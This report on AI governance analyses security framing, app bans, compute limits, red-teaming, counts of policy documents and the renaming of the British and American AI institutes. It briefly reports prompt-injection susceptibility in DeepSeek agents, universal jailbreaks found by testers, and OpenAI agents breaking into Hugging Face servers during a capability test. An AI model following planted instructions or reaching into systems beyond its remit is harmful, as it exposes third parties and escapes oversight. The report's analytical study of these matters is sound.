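Security theatre also occurs outside national security. A hospital bracelet is a consumer measure, and during the COVID-19 pandemic critics complained of "hygiene theatre" when businesses scrubbed surfaces to stop a virus that mostly spread through the air. National security framing adds classification, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a measure works.

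### Bans on foreign apps and models

In December 2022 Congress banned TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, from federal government devices. Officials feared that Beijing could force ByteDance to hand over data on Americans or to influence what they watched. The ban was meant to protect the information on officials' phones, along with where they went and whom they knew.

Some of the evidence was public. That same month, ByteDance admitted that employees had obtained journalists' user data while trying to find the source of leaks. This proved that staff could misuse the data, but not that the Chinese government had asked them to. The US government also had classified evidence. When the Supreme Court upheld a much broader law against TikTok in January 2025, the justices said they had relied only on the public record.

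Deleting the app stops it from collecting data on that phone. It does not stop collection on an official's personal phone, which the official often carries too, or sales by data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information. In 2023 researchers at Duke University bought data on American military personnel from brokers for as little as 12 cents a record. Many American apps supply data to this market. A foreign intelligence service with a small budget and a front company could have learned a good deal from brokers without TikTok.

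Congress has since partly addressed that problem. A 2024 law forbids data brokers to sell sensitive data to China and other designated adversaries, or to companies they control, and Justice Department rules followed in 2025. These restrictions are much less well known than the TikTok ban but probably matter more, although a buyer can still conceal its identity by using an intermediary.

A good defence of the device ban is that it causes almost no disruption. Few officials need TikTok for their work, and any employer can decide what goes on its own phones. Closing one channel is worthwhile even when others stay open. The ban became more disruptive when some states went further. Texas, for example, extended it to public universities, where it hindered academics who study the app. The ban becomes theatre if politicians present it as having solved the problem of foreign access to Americans' data.

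Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, Australia, Taiwan and several American states banned it from government devices. They did so mainly because the app stores conversations on servers in China, which anyone could check in the company's privacy policy. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can run the models on their own computers without sending anything to China. Fear of data collection therefore justifies banning the app but not the models.

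Justifying a ban on the model requires other evidence, and some exists. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted where the agents would encounter them. This is a reason not to give such an agent access to a ministry's email, wherever the server is, and it would apply equally to an American model that performed as badly.

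Neither kind of ban stops a civil servant from pasting a confidential memo into an unapproved American chatbot. Defenders of the bans answer that an American company is subject to American courts, while a Chinese one may be unable to refuse its government. That difference matters for espionage, but if the worry is confidential documents leaving government control, allowing only approved tools would cover more of the risk than banning tools from particular countries.

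### Limits on computing power

Governments have also tried to control AI through the computing power that developers use. President Biden's 2023 order singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and American export controls restrict the most powerful chips. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that such limits give "misplaced reassurance" because they look strict but leave open other routes to dangerous AI.

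Gupta and Reddie point out that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than a leading AI chip. They also describe a Chinese dataset for training software to recognise radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. These examples show that AI can be used as a weapon without much computing power. They are weaker evidence against Biden's threshold, which was mostly meant to catch general models that could help an amateur with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A program that recognises ships can't help with either. DeepSeek-R1 is a better example, since it is a general model and its developer trained it on chips that complied with the export rules.

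The argument for these limits is that officials can measure computing power before a model exists, but can measure what the model does only afterwards. A threshold can be a sensible way to choose which models to examine more closely, provided someone then examines them. Slowing a rival down may also be worthwhile even if the rival eventually develops the same technology.

Gupta and Reddie are most convincing on the changes to the rules. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that extended controls from chips to some trained models. Within four months it announced it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December the administration allowed sales of powerful chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie observe that nobody had specified what "weaponization" the controls were supposed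 to prevent, so nobody had to show that relaxing them was safe. In Schneier's terms, officials had started at step three, because they could tighten or loosen the limit but had no agreed description of the risk to check it against.

### Is AI red-teaming theatre?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, as the airport testers did. For an AI model, this usually means trying to make it misbehave, for instance by persuading it to explain how to build a bomb. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined AI industry cases and the research literature to ask whether the practice was a silver bullet or security theatre.

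Feffer and colleagues found little agreement about the purpose of red-teaming, which version of a system testers should attack, who should do it and with what resources, or what should happen to the results. A company that says it red-teamed a model can mean that fifty specialists spent three months on it or that a few contractors spent an afternoon. Feffer and colleagues accepted that red-teaming could be valuable, and that companies might be using it well out of public view. They directed their charge of theatre at people who presented it as an answer to every risk.

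A red team's failure to break a system proves very little about whether the system is secure. Suppose one attempt in every thousand would get past a model's safeguards. A team that makes 500 independent attempts has a 61% chance of finding nothing (0.999^500), but if members of the public then make a million similar attempts, about a thousand will succeed. The airport tests were informative because the testers repeatedly succeeded, which proved that weaknesses existed.

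Testing practice has changed considerably since 2024. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most powerful general models to carry out and document adversarial testing. Government institutes also test some models before release, and the June 2026 US order gives participating developers a formal route for this. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported finding universal jailbreaks (methods that get around a model's safeguards across many requests) in every system it had tested. But it also reported that finding one took ten minutes of expert time in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

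Much of the earlier work lacked a figure like that last one. It measures how much harder an attack has become, so a company can compare one model with the next and a critic can dispute the method. Seven hours may stop a casual attacker but won't stop a determined expert. The figure covers only deliberate misuse, not bad answers to innocent questions.

It is less clear whether the results affect decisions. Under the US order, participation is voluntary, and a bad result doesn't oblige a developer to delay a release. European law is stricter, since it requires developers to test for, assess and reduce the most serious risks. Defenders of voluntary testing say that companies share more with testers who can't punish them, which is plausible. They also say that companies quietly fix flaws found before release.

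Schneier's fourth step, considering the risks a security measure creates, now matters for AI tests too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The test was not theatre, because it revealed a dangerous capability, but it also exposed another company's servers to that capability.

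## Counting what AI policy documents and budgets cover

Governments usually produce bills, orders, regulations and budget lines for the risks they prioritise. Counting these shows which risks officials have acted on, or at least written about, which may differ from those that voters and experts name in surveys. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) sorted 684 US federal documents by the AI risks and sectors they mention and compared the results with expert opinion.

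### How the count works

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University maintains. According to the Observatory's *Documentation*, its staff try to include every enacted or proposed federal law and regulation since 2020 that directly addresses AI. They also include executive orders and agency documents of wide interest. Hung and colleagues used the federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

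Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, scored each document from 1 to 3 on 24 risks and 14 sectors. A score of 1 means no mention, 2 means a brief mention, and 3 means the document sets out explicit measures, typically in a paragraph or more for a risk and several sentences for a sector.

Hung and colleagues then calculated two figures for each item. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention it, and depth is the share of those mentions that score a 3. Privacy, for example, appears in 184 documents, so its breadth is 184/684, or 27%. Of these, 48 go into detail, so its depth is 48/184, or 26%.

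| Item | Documents | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sectors** | | | |
| National security | 415 | 61% | 68% |
| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 25% | 39% |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 14% | 39% |
| **Risks** | | | |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| AI that performs unreliably | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 39% |
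| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 19% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 3% | 5% |

The scores are part of a wider MIT project that covers more than 1,000 documents, mostly American. The researchers chose Claude after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Six documents is a small sample for checking 24 risks, some of which may hardly have appeared in them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to find coverage where a document merely uses governance language. The initiative was still running a systematic validation study when it published the map.

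The line between national security and ordinary safety is especially uncertain. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) sorted 883 AGORA documents by main purpose, using two commercial language models and a scoring method developed for the paper. The three methods gave similar totals for competition, civil rights and industrial policy, but differed mainly over whether a document belonged under national security or under safety and security, because rules on hacking fit both. Claude could put a document under several sectors, which reduces this problem, but it still had to classify rules on hacking as national security or not.

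### Is there a security bias?

The sector counts look like strong evidence of a security bias. National security appears in more than twice as many documents as health care and more than four times as many as finance, usually in more detail. Security flaws in AI systems are the most frequently covered risk. Power centralization appears in only 21 documents, and only one covers it in detail, although the experts in the 272-person survey ranked it as their second-greatest concern.

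But the sector count records where people use AI, regardless of what risks they see in it. Section 346 of the 2024 defence act orders a pilot programme that uses AI to plan the refuelling of aircraft in flight. A provision like this concerns national security but doesn't treat AI as a threat. The Pentagon buys a lot of AI, so many of the 415 documents may just be about buying and using it.

The risk counts are a better test of the claim of a security bias, and they support it much less. More documents mention privacy than mention cyberattacks and weapons, and more than twice as many mention unreliable AI, which can cause harm without an attacker. Discrimination gets less coverage than cyberattacks and weapons but is hardly neglected. Fewer documents mention it, but those that do are just as likely to go into detail, and 37 documents cover it in detail, compared with 48 for cyberattacks and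 weapons.

More documents also seem to cover fraud than weapons, 160 compared with 112. However, an appendix to the study prints the definition of cyberattacks and weapons under the heading for fraud, and the definition of fraud under the heading for weapons. The counts are correct if only the definitions are misplaced, but if the headings are wrong, 160 documents concern weapons and 112 concern fraud. Either way, the comparison between privacy and weapons is unaffected.

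The documents do not favour catastrophic risks in general either. AI that pursues its own goals, the subject of most warnings about human extinction, appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination. Only nine documents mention risks from AI agents interacting with one another, and all nine date from before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The documents mostly leave out AI's effect on the economy and society. Inequality, power centralization and environmental harm each appear in fewer than 40 documents. Hung and colleagues suggest that these harms are harder to agree on and often have no obvious body responsible for them, whereas privacy and computer security already have rules that officials can adapt. This would explain the pattern at least as well as a security frame does.

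### Coverage and vulnerability

A risk may deserve more documents in one sector than in another, so Hung and colleagues compared coverage with vulnerability. The experts in the earlier survey had rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, from 1 to 5. The formula for the gap is:

gap = (*V* − 1) / 4 − *S*

*V* is the vulnerability rating, which the formula converts to a scale from 0 to 1. *S* is the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector.

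The rating for finance and fraud is 5, which converts to 1.0. About 32 of the 160 documents on fraud (20%) mention finance, so the gap is 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80. By comparison, 44% of the documents on false or misleading information mention national security. If national security also had a rating of 5 for that risk, the gap would be 0.56.

Each sector has 24 gaps, one for each risk. Hung and colleagues combine them by squaring the gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. Finance has the largest combined gap of the 14 sectors.

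Hung and colleagues say the gap formula is only good for ranking sectors. It subtracts a share of documents from an opinion about danger, which are different kinds of quantity, so a gap of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the necessary rules are missing. The gap for finance would fall to zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, including any that deal only with fake sexual images, which the study puts in the same category. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector with far too much coverage would score as badly as one with far too little. This matters less in practice because nearly all the gaps are positive.

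A second version of the formula accounts for depth of coverage by replacing *S* with √(*S* × *D*′), where *D*′ = 0.1 + 0.9*D*. *D* is the share of documents that go into detail, among those that mention both the risk and the sector. If half of the 32 documents that mention both fraud and finance went into detail, the gap would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. If none did, it would rise to 0.86.

On this version, finance and health care have the largest combined gaps, followed by national security. Lowering the 0.1 in the formula to 0.05 moves national security ahead of health care. So although documents mention national security more than any other sector, they still cover it less than its vulnerability rating would suggest. Critics can use the formula to argue that finance deserves more attention, but it doesn't show that national security gets too much.

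### What the archive leaves out

AGORA excludes general laws that don't mention AI, even when they apply to it. For example, it omits laws against racial discrimination in lending, which apply whether a clerk or a computer makes the decision. The Observatory says it leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include new guidance on applying the act to AI. Finance and health care were heavily regulated long before AI, so they may need fewer new documents than their coverage gaps suggest. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this but think AI could create problems that older rules don't fully address, such as decisions nobody can explain.

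The archive also leaves out classified documents, which would mostly add to the national security total.

The count gives every document the same weight, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as an executive order. It therefore measures attention more than law. The security bias is much stronger among enacted texts alone. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers 147 AI-related texts that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 (76%) came from the National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy and authorise military spending.

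This is partly because the Observatory's staff split each defence act into separate documents in the archive, usually one for each section on AI. The act for fiscal 2026 alone accounts for 37, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4*. Together with the earlier 111, that makes 148 documents from six acts.

To estimate roughly how much this could inflate the figures of Hung and colleagues, suppose all 148 were among their 684 documents and all mentioned national security. Counting each act once would remove 142 documents, leaving 273 out of 542 that mention national security, or 50% instead of 61%. Splitting up the acts therefore exaggerates national security's lead but doesn't create it. The archive may also include bills for the same acts as proposals, which would exaggerate the lead further.

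The defence acts also suggest that security framing can change law without emergency powers. Congress passes one every year, usually with support from both parties, while most other AI bills never pass. Anyone who wants an AI provision enacted therefore has a reason to connect it to defence. The 2021 act, for example, ordered a study of deceptive online targeting of service members and their families. Online deception is usually an everyday harm, but it could go into a defence bill because these victims had ties to the military.

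Bills that members of Congress introduce look quite different. In *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) used software to group 1,804 state and federal AI bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025 by their vocabulary. None of the seven resulting themes was national security. The most common themes in Congress were task forces to study AI (122 bills), education (58) and AI-generated content such as deepfakes (45). However, Pham and colleagues excluded about 89 budget bills, which may have included the defence acts.

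A provision in a defence act may have little effect. In the second part of its analysis, the Emerging Technology Observatory found that the 147 enacted texts mostly order studies and evaluations, support research or training, and bring people together. Few place concrete requirements on AI systems. One exception is a section of the 2026 act that gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Security is the risk the texts address most often, followed by reliability.

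### What states make laws about

State laws give some idea of what American politicians do about AI when others are mainly responsible for national security. These laws mostly address everyday harms. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) counts 136 new state laws on AI up to November 2025, of which 65 concern deepfakes. A Texas law, for instance, gives websites 72 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request.

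In 2026 state lawmakers turned to companion chatbots, which people talk to like a friend or partner. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, including 14 on these chatbots. Most of the 14 build on earlier laws in California and New York, which require companies to warn users that the chatbot isn't human and to address risks such as self-harm. Republicans fully controlled eight of the states that passed the new chatbot laws, and Democrats six. States also passed at least six laws that restrict how health insurers use AI.

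Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of cross-industry protections against algorithmic discrimination. No state passed such a bill in 2025, and in 2026 Colorado greatly narrowed the one it had passed in 2024. States have done more on hiring. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap Up* reports that they are moving beyond rules on telling job applicants about the use of AI, and adding audits and duties to prevent discrimination. Legislators may find it easier to agree on rules for one familiar setting than for every company that uses an algorithm.

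State laws suggest that legislators prefer risks with somebody to blame even when nobody invokes national security, so that framing is probably not the main reason for the preference. Nearly half of the states' 2025 AI laws dealt with deepfakes, which usually have a culprit, while broad rules on discrimination, which usually has none, failed. Most of the 2025 laws put no duties on private companies that build or use AI, and many of these punish individuals who misuse it. The chatbot laws are a partial exception, since they deal with harm that can occur without any user or company intending it.

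Little state AI legislation addresses extreme risks. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), 2.9% of the bills concern the most advanced models, compared with 9.6% for employment. California and New York passed reporting laws for such models in 2025, and by July 2026 only Illinois looked likely to follow.

States don't always focus on everyday harms either. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by state AI committees, found that the committees discussed risks in much less depth than benefits. In health care, 63% of the committees covered benefits and 47% covered risks. In agriculture, none mentioned any risks.

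The contrast between Congress and the states can't isolate the effect of the security frame, because the Constitution makes defence a federal responsibility. Washington also influences what the states do. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but said the federal government should not override laws on certain subjects, including child safety. Brennen thinks this may have encouraged states to choose those subjects, though chatbots and children would probably have attracted attention anyway.

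### Following the money

Budgets should be a stricter test of priority than documents, which cost little to write, and they also show large differences. For fiscal 2024, the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI. Congress allowed the national standards agency to spend up to $10 million that year on the new US AI Safety Institute, which was to test advanced models. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, had about $426 million for all its work, including AI.

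Most of the Pentagon's money was for using AI to make the armed forces better at dealing with rivals, while the institute's was for finding out what could go wrong with AI. The difference between the two budgets therefore does not mean that the government cared 180 times as much about AI's security risks as about its safety. A defence programme may make an AI risk worse, for instance by putting an unreliable system into service. Military spending shows the priority given to military competition, and only the part spent on testing and safeguards shows the priority given to AI risk.

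Later defence requests are even harder to compare. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, a category that includes drones as well as the software that guides them. This figure and the $1.8 billion cover different things, so they don't show that spending rose sevenfold in two years.

British spending offers a closer comparison because both sums were for managing AI risk. In 2023 the government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help existing regulators develop AI skills and tools. Those regulators deal with most everyday harms, such as unfair lending and misuse of personal data, so the tenfold difference looks like a clear preference for addressing the most advanced models and their extreme risks.

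The true difference in spending is probably smaller, because regulators also pay for AI work out of their ordinary budgets, where a lawyer investigating a biased lending system doesn't appear as AI spending. The institute also had to hire a technical staff from scratch, in competition with AI companies. But the £10 million is shared among many regulators. If ten split it evenly, each would have £1 million, enough for perhaps ten specialists for one year.

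The British money also went to the institute before the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The government therefore first favoured advanced AI under the label of safety, and the new name can't explain that preference.

### Did extreme risks crowd out everyday harms?

Hoes and Gilardi found no sign in their experiments that a few headlines about extinction distract readers from everyday harms. Records of what governments and funders did after spring 2023, when prominent researchers and company heads warned of extinction, provide a different kind of test because they cover months or years of real decisions.

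*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews this evidence and finds the claim of distraction largely unsupported. One of its examples is President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which came a few months after the warnings and still dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. The order is good evidence against the strong claim that concern about extinction stops governments from addressing any other risk, but it might have done more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

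Charitable funding also held up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Some of them may have given more because they feared that extinction was getting too much attention. If so, the warnings about extinction increased funding for work on present harms rather than crowding it out.

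Pham and colleagues report each theme's yearly share of state and federal AI bills, which allows a rough test for legislation. Their 2025 figures run only to mid-April.

| Theme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and other AI-generated content | 17.8% | 32.9% | 21.6% |
| Consumer protection and rules for AI systems | 16.3% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| Law enforcement, including facial recognition | 12.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |

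Consumer protection's share fell somewhat in 2024 but had recovered by early 2025, and its number of bills rose throughout. Law enforcement was the only theme whose number of bills fell in 2024. If another issue displaced it, the most likely one is deepfakes, which were a big worry in an election year. That would mean one everyday harm crowded out another, but the figures can't prove this, because legislators may have dropped facial recognition for other reasons, such as having already passed the laws they wanted.

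Extinction risk may also have received too little attention to draw much away from other risks. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news about AI from 27 countries and found that existential risks made up a small part of the coverage. Societal risks, including economic and political ones, received the most coverage, followed by risks to legal rights.

These tests all concern warnings of extinction, and a national security frame could have a different effect. A foundation that reads about extinction can keep funding work on bias, whereas a president who decides that AI is a race against China may see rules on bias as an obstacle. To test this, researchers would need to follow one government over time and check whether its work on everyday harms declined after officials adopted a security frame. They would also need to compare it with a similar government that didn't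 adopt one, to account for other changes in AI and politics. Hung and colleagues combine six years of documents into one total, so their study can't show a decline. But AGORA records the date of each document, so counting them by year would be an easy first step.

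## Case histories: AI institutes in Britain and the United States

A case history follows one institution over time, so unlike a count of documents, it can show whether work on everyday harms declined after officials began to talk about security. If an institute stopped testing for bias before its minister adopted the language of security, that language did not stop the tests. Case histories also make it possible to check the reasons officials give. If a minister promises that somebody else will deal with bias, later records can support or contradict that.

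The weakness of case histories is that several explanations can fit the same events. A government may steer an AI institute towards security because the security frame persuaded officials, because AI became more dangerous, because the change pleases a political party or an ally, or because other agencies are handling the non-security work. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and each removed "safety" from its institute's name in 2025. Comparing them helps to separate these explanations, though two cases can't establish which is right.

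### What Britain first asked of its institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on November 2, 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its main job was to test the most advanced AI models. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

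The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), lists four areas for early tests. One was whether models could help criminals and attackers, for example with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. Another was societal impact, including privacy harms, biased answers and systemic discrimination. The other two areas were how well models' safeguards worked and whether people might lose control of models. DSIT expected the list to grow.

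Even in 2023, though, the government was more interested in extreme risks. The summit concentrated on misuse and loss of control, according to its *AI Safety Summit introduction*. DSIT also argued that a state body should test for national security risks because only governments have the secret knowledge such tests require. It gave no comparable reason for testing for bias, where it planned to build on the work of others, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society.

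The institute still did some work on bias. AI Safety Institute (2024) describes an experiment in which a language model gave career advice to invented teenagers, as a friend might. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent. If the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomacy 13% of the time and becoming a historian 74%. The researchers also repeated an earlier study of image generators and found that newer models produced better pictures but the same stereotypes.

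The institute had prepared such demonstrations for the summit but warned that they were not robust research. It planned more work on AI's effects on society, especially on people's psychology and beliefs.

### A new name in Munich

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute's name until February 14, 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also gave it a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images.

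Ten days later Kyle explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. Kyle (2025) wrote that the past 18 months had seen a "clear upward trend in AI system capabilities most relevant to national security". He added that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. On bias and freedom of speech, he assured Onwurah that "those matters are being addressed by my Department". He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant scheme, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

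Kyle ended the letter by warning that security risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from human enemies, and that Britain must not ignore them. Loss of control, a non-adversarial risk, therefore stayed within the institute's remit.

Ministers and officials presented the renaming as a fresh start, but also as one that changed very little. Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its "focus from the start has been on security". Kyle's statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described the new name as a better reflection of priorities the team had "always focussed on".

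Critics objected most to the exclusion of bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about it, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He feared that if the government took no interest in the data used to train AI models, the largest internet platforms would make the decisions about it.

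Other critics disliked the new direction for different reasons. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) criticises the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and warns that advanced AI has security holes that make it risky for military use. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation complains that the government was "doubling down" on a narrow focus on risk when it could have created a centre to help organisations use AI. Like Hogarth, Bhatti evidently thought the institute's focus was already narrow.

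### Was security always the focus?

DSIT went further than Hogarth. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025) quotes a DSIT spokesperson as saying that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities for the Institute". For bias, this misdescribes the original plan, because DSIT's 2023 founding paper included biased outputs and systemic discrimination in a box headed "Evaluation priorities".

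It is much more accurate as a description of what the institute went on to do. The institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities, along with their safeguards. AISI's blog, where it announces its work, lists 25 posts from February 2024 up to the renaming and 72 more from then until late October 2026. Bias and discrimination do not appear in any of the 97 titles or summaries. The career advice experiment is in a February 2024 post about the institute's general approach.

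A blog is an incomplete record, because the institute keeps some of its work confidential and a paper can deal with bias without mentioning it in its summary. But if the institute had had a busy programme on bias, some sign of it would probably have appeared on the blog in the year before the renaming. Kyle seems to have made official a change that had already happened. Making it official still matters, because DSIT had expected the institute's interests to widen as it grew, and after February 2025 a researcher there who wanted to return to bias would have had to argue against the minister's published position.

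The rest of the programme changed less. The table compares the 2023 plan with AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025.

| Founding paper, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Help for criminals and attackers | Cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse |
| Loss of human control | Autonomous systems |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Human influence |
| Psychological and other effects on society | Societal resilience |
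| Privacy harms | No area of its own |
| Bias and discrimination | No area of its own |

Some of the surviving work deals with everyday harms that involve no adversary. AISI lists emotional dependence on chatbots designed to seem human among its societal resilience priorities. In December 2025 it published a survey of 2,028 people about using AI for companionship and emotional support. It also reported that some users of a companion app described symptoms of withdrawal when the service went down. Its researchers have also examined whether chatbots misinform voters and why they flatter users.

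When the institute became a security body, it therefore explicitly dropped one everyday harm, bias, but expanded its work on another, fraud. It gained a specialist fraud team, and in 2026 it published a method for measuring how much AI models help fraudsters. The most obvious difference between the two harms is that fraud has a culprit, which fits the prediction that a security body will take on harms that resemble its existing work.

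The institute's attention to hacking grew later. The ten posts on its blog with "cyber" in the title all date from 2026, about a year or more after the renaming. By then the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. These new abilities can explain the increased attention to hacking, whereas the renaming happened too long before it to be the cause.

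### Who took over bias in Britain

The Fairness Innovation Challenge ended in March 2025, about a month after Kyle cited it in answer to Onwurah. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), it gave four projects a total of just over £465,000, less than half of one percent of the £100 million the government had committed to the taskforce that became the institute.

The projects produced useful results for the money. In one, researchers gave language models sets of eight CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, and had each model rank them 200 times for each job. The models showed racial and gender bias, but its direction depended on the job. One model tended to prefer women for a post in human resources and men for a post as a senior software engineer. All four projects found some bias in the systems they examined, so the problem remained when the scheme closed.

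Kyle's other example, AI assurance, had just moved from the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the government's data ethics team, which DSIT split up three weeks before the renaming. According to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the assurance work went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, while work on privacy and on responsible AI in public services went to the Government Digital Service. In October, a minister confirmed in answer to a parliamentary question that this was still the arrangement (Murray, *Innovation*, 2025).

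DSIT justified the split by arguing that ethics specialists do more good beside the people introducing AI than in a separate unit. That is reasonable, and the specialists kept their jobs, but a specialist in a unit created to promote AI may find it harder to recommend against using it.

Ministers later relied mainly on existing laws. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2025) told Parliament in November that equality and data protection law applied to AI and that the government was supporting regulators to deal with biased algorithms. He mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge in the past tense. The two regulators that had helped with it, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, still work on AI.

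So the regulators kept a responsibility for bias that they already had, rather than taking it over from the institute. They can act when a biased hiring tool breaks the law. The institute, by contrast, has access to the most advanced models before their release. In their answers, the ministers did not name a body that would use such access to look for bias.

Priorities other than security also competed with this work. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports that in May 2026 DSIT redirected its work on a data and AI ethics framework for the public sector towards a new National Data Library. The minister, Ian Murray, said the department needed to concentrate on replacing outdated computer systems. DSIT left the existing guidance online and continued a compulsory scheme for recording how public bodies use algorithms.

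In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the AI Security Institute moves to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and the culture department takes over online safety and misinformation. Sunak's government had assigned misinformation and loss of control to a single institute, but they now belong to different departments. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the new AI minister's responsibilities were split between two departments, whereas DSIT had been able to consider AI as a whole.

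### How the American institute lost its name

The break was sharper in the United States, where President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican party's 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. No AI accident or discovery explained the timing, and the order contained security measures, such as requiring developers of the largest models to report test results.

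The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, continued after the order ended. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He gave a public reason nearly opposite to Kyle's, complaining that censorship and regulation had gone on "under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer hold back innovators.

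Yet most of the work Lutnick gave the centre concerned national security. It was to test AI systems for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess AI from rival countries for hidden flaws. The second task later included tests of DeepSeek's models. Lutnick attacked the use of national security to justify regulation but still used it to decide what the centre should study. A researcher who relied only on the centre's new name or only on his speech would have misjudged its planned work.

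The administration's objections to work on bias and misinformation had more to do with party politics than with national security. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. This instruction was in a section about protecting free speech, so it did not depend on a claim that other risks were a greater threat to the nation.

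### Mythos and the order of June 2026

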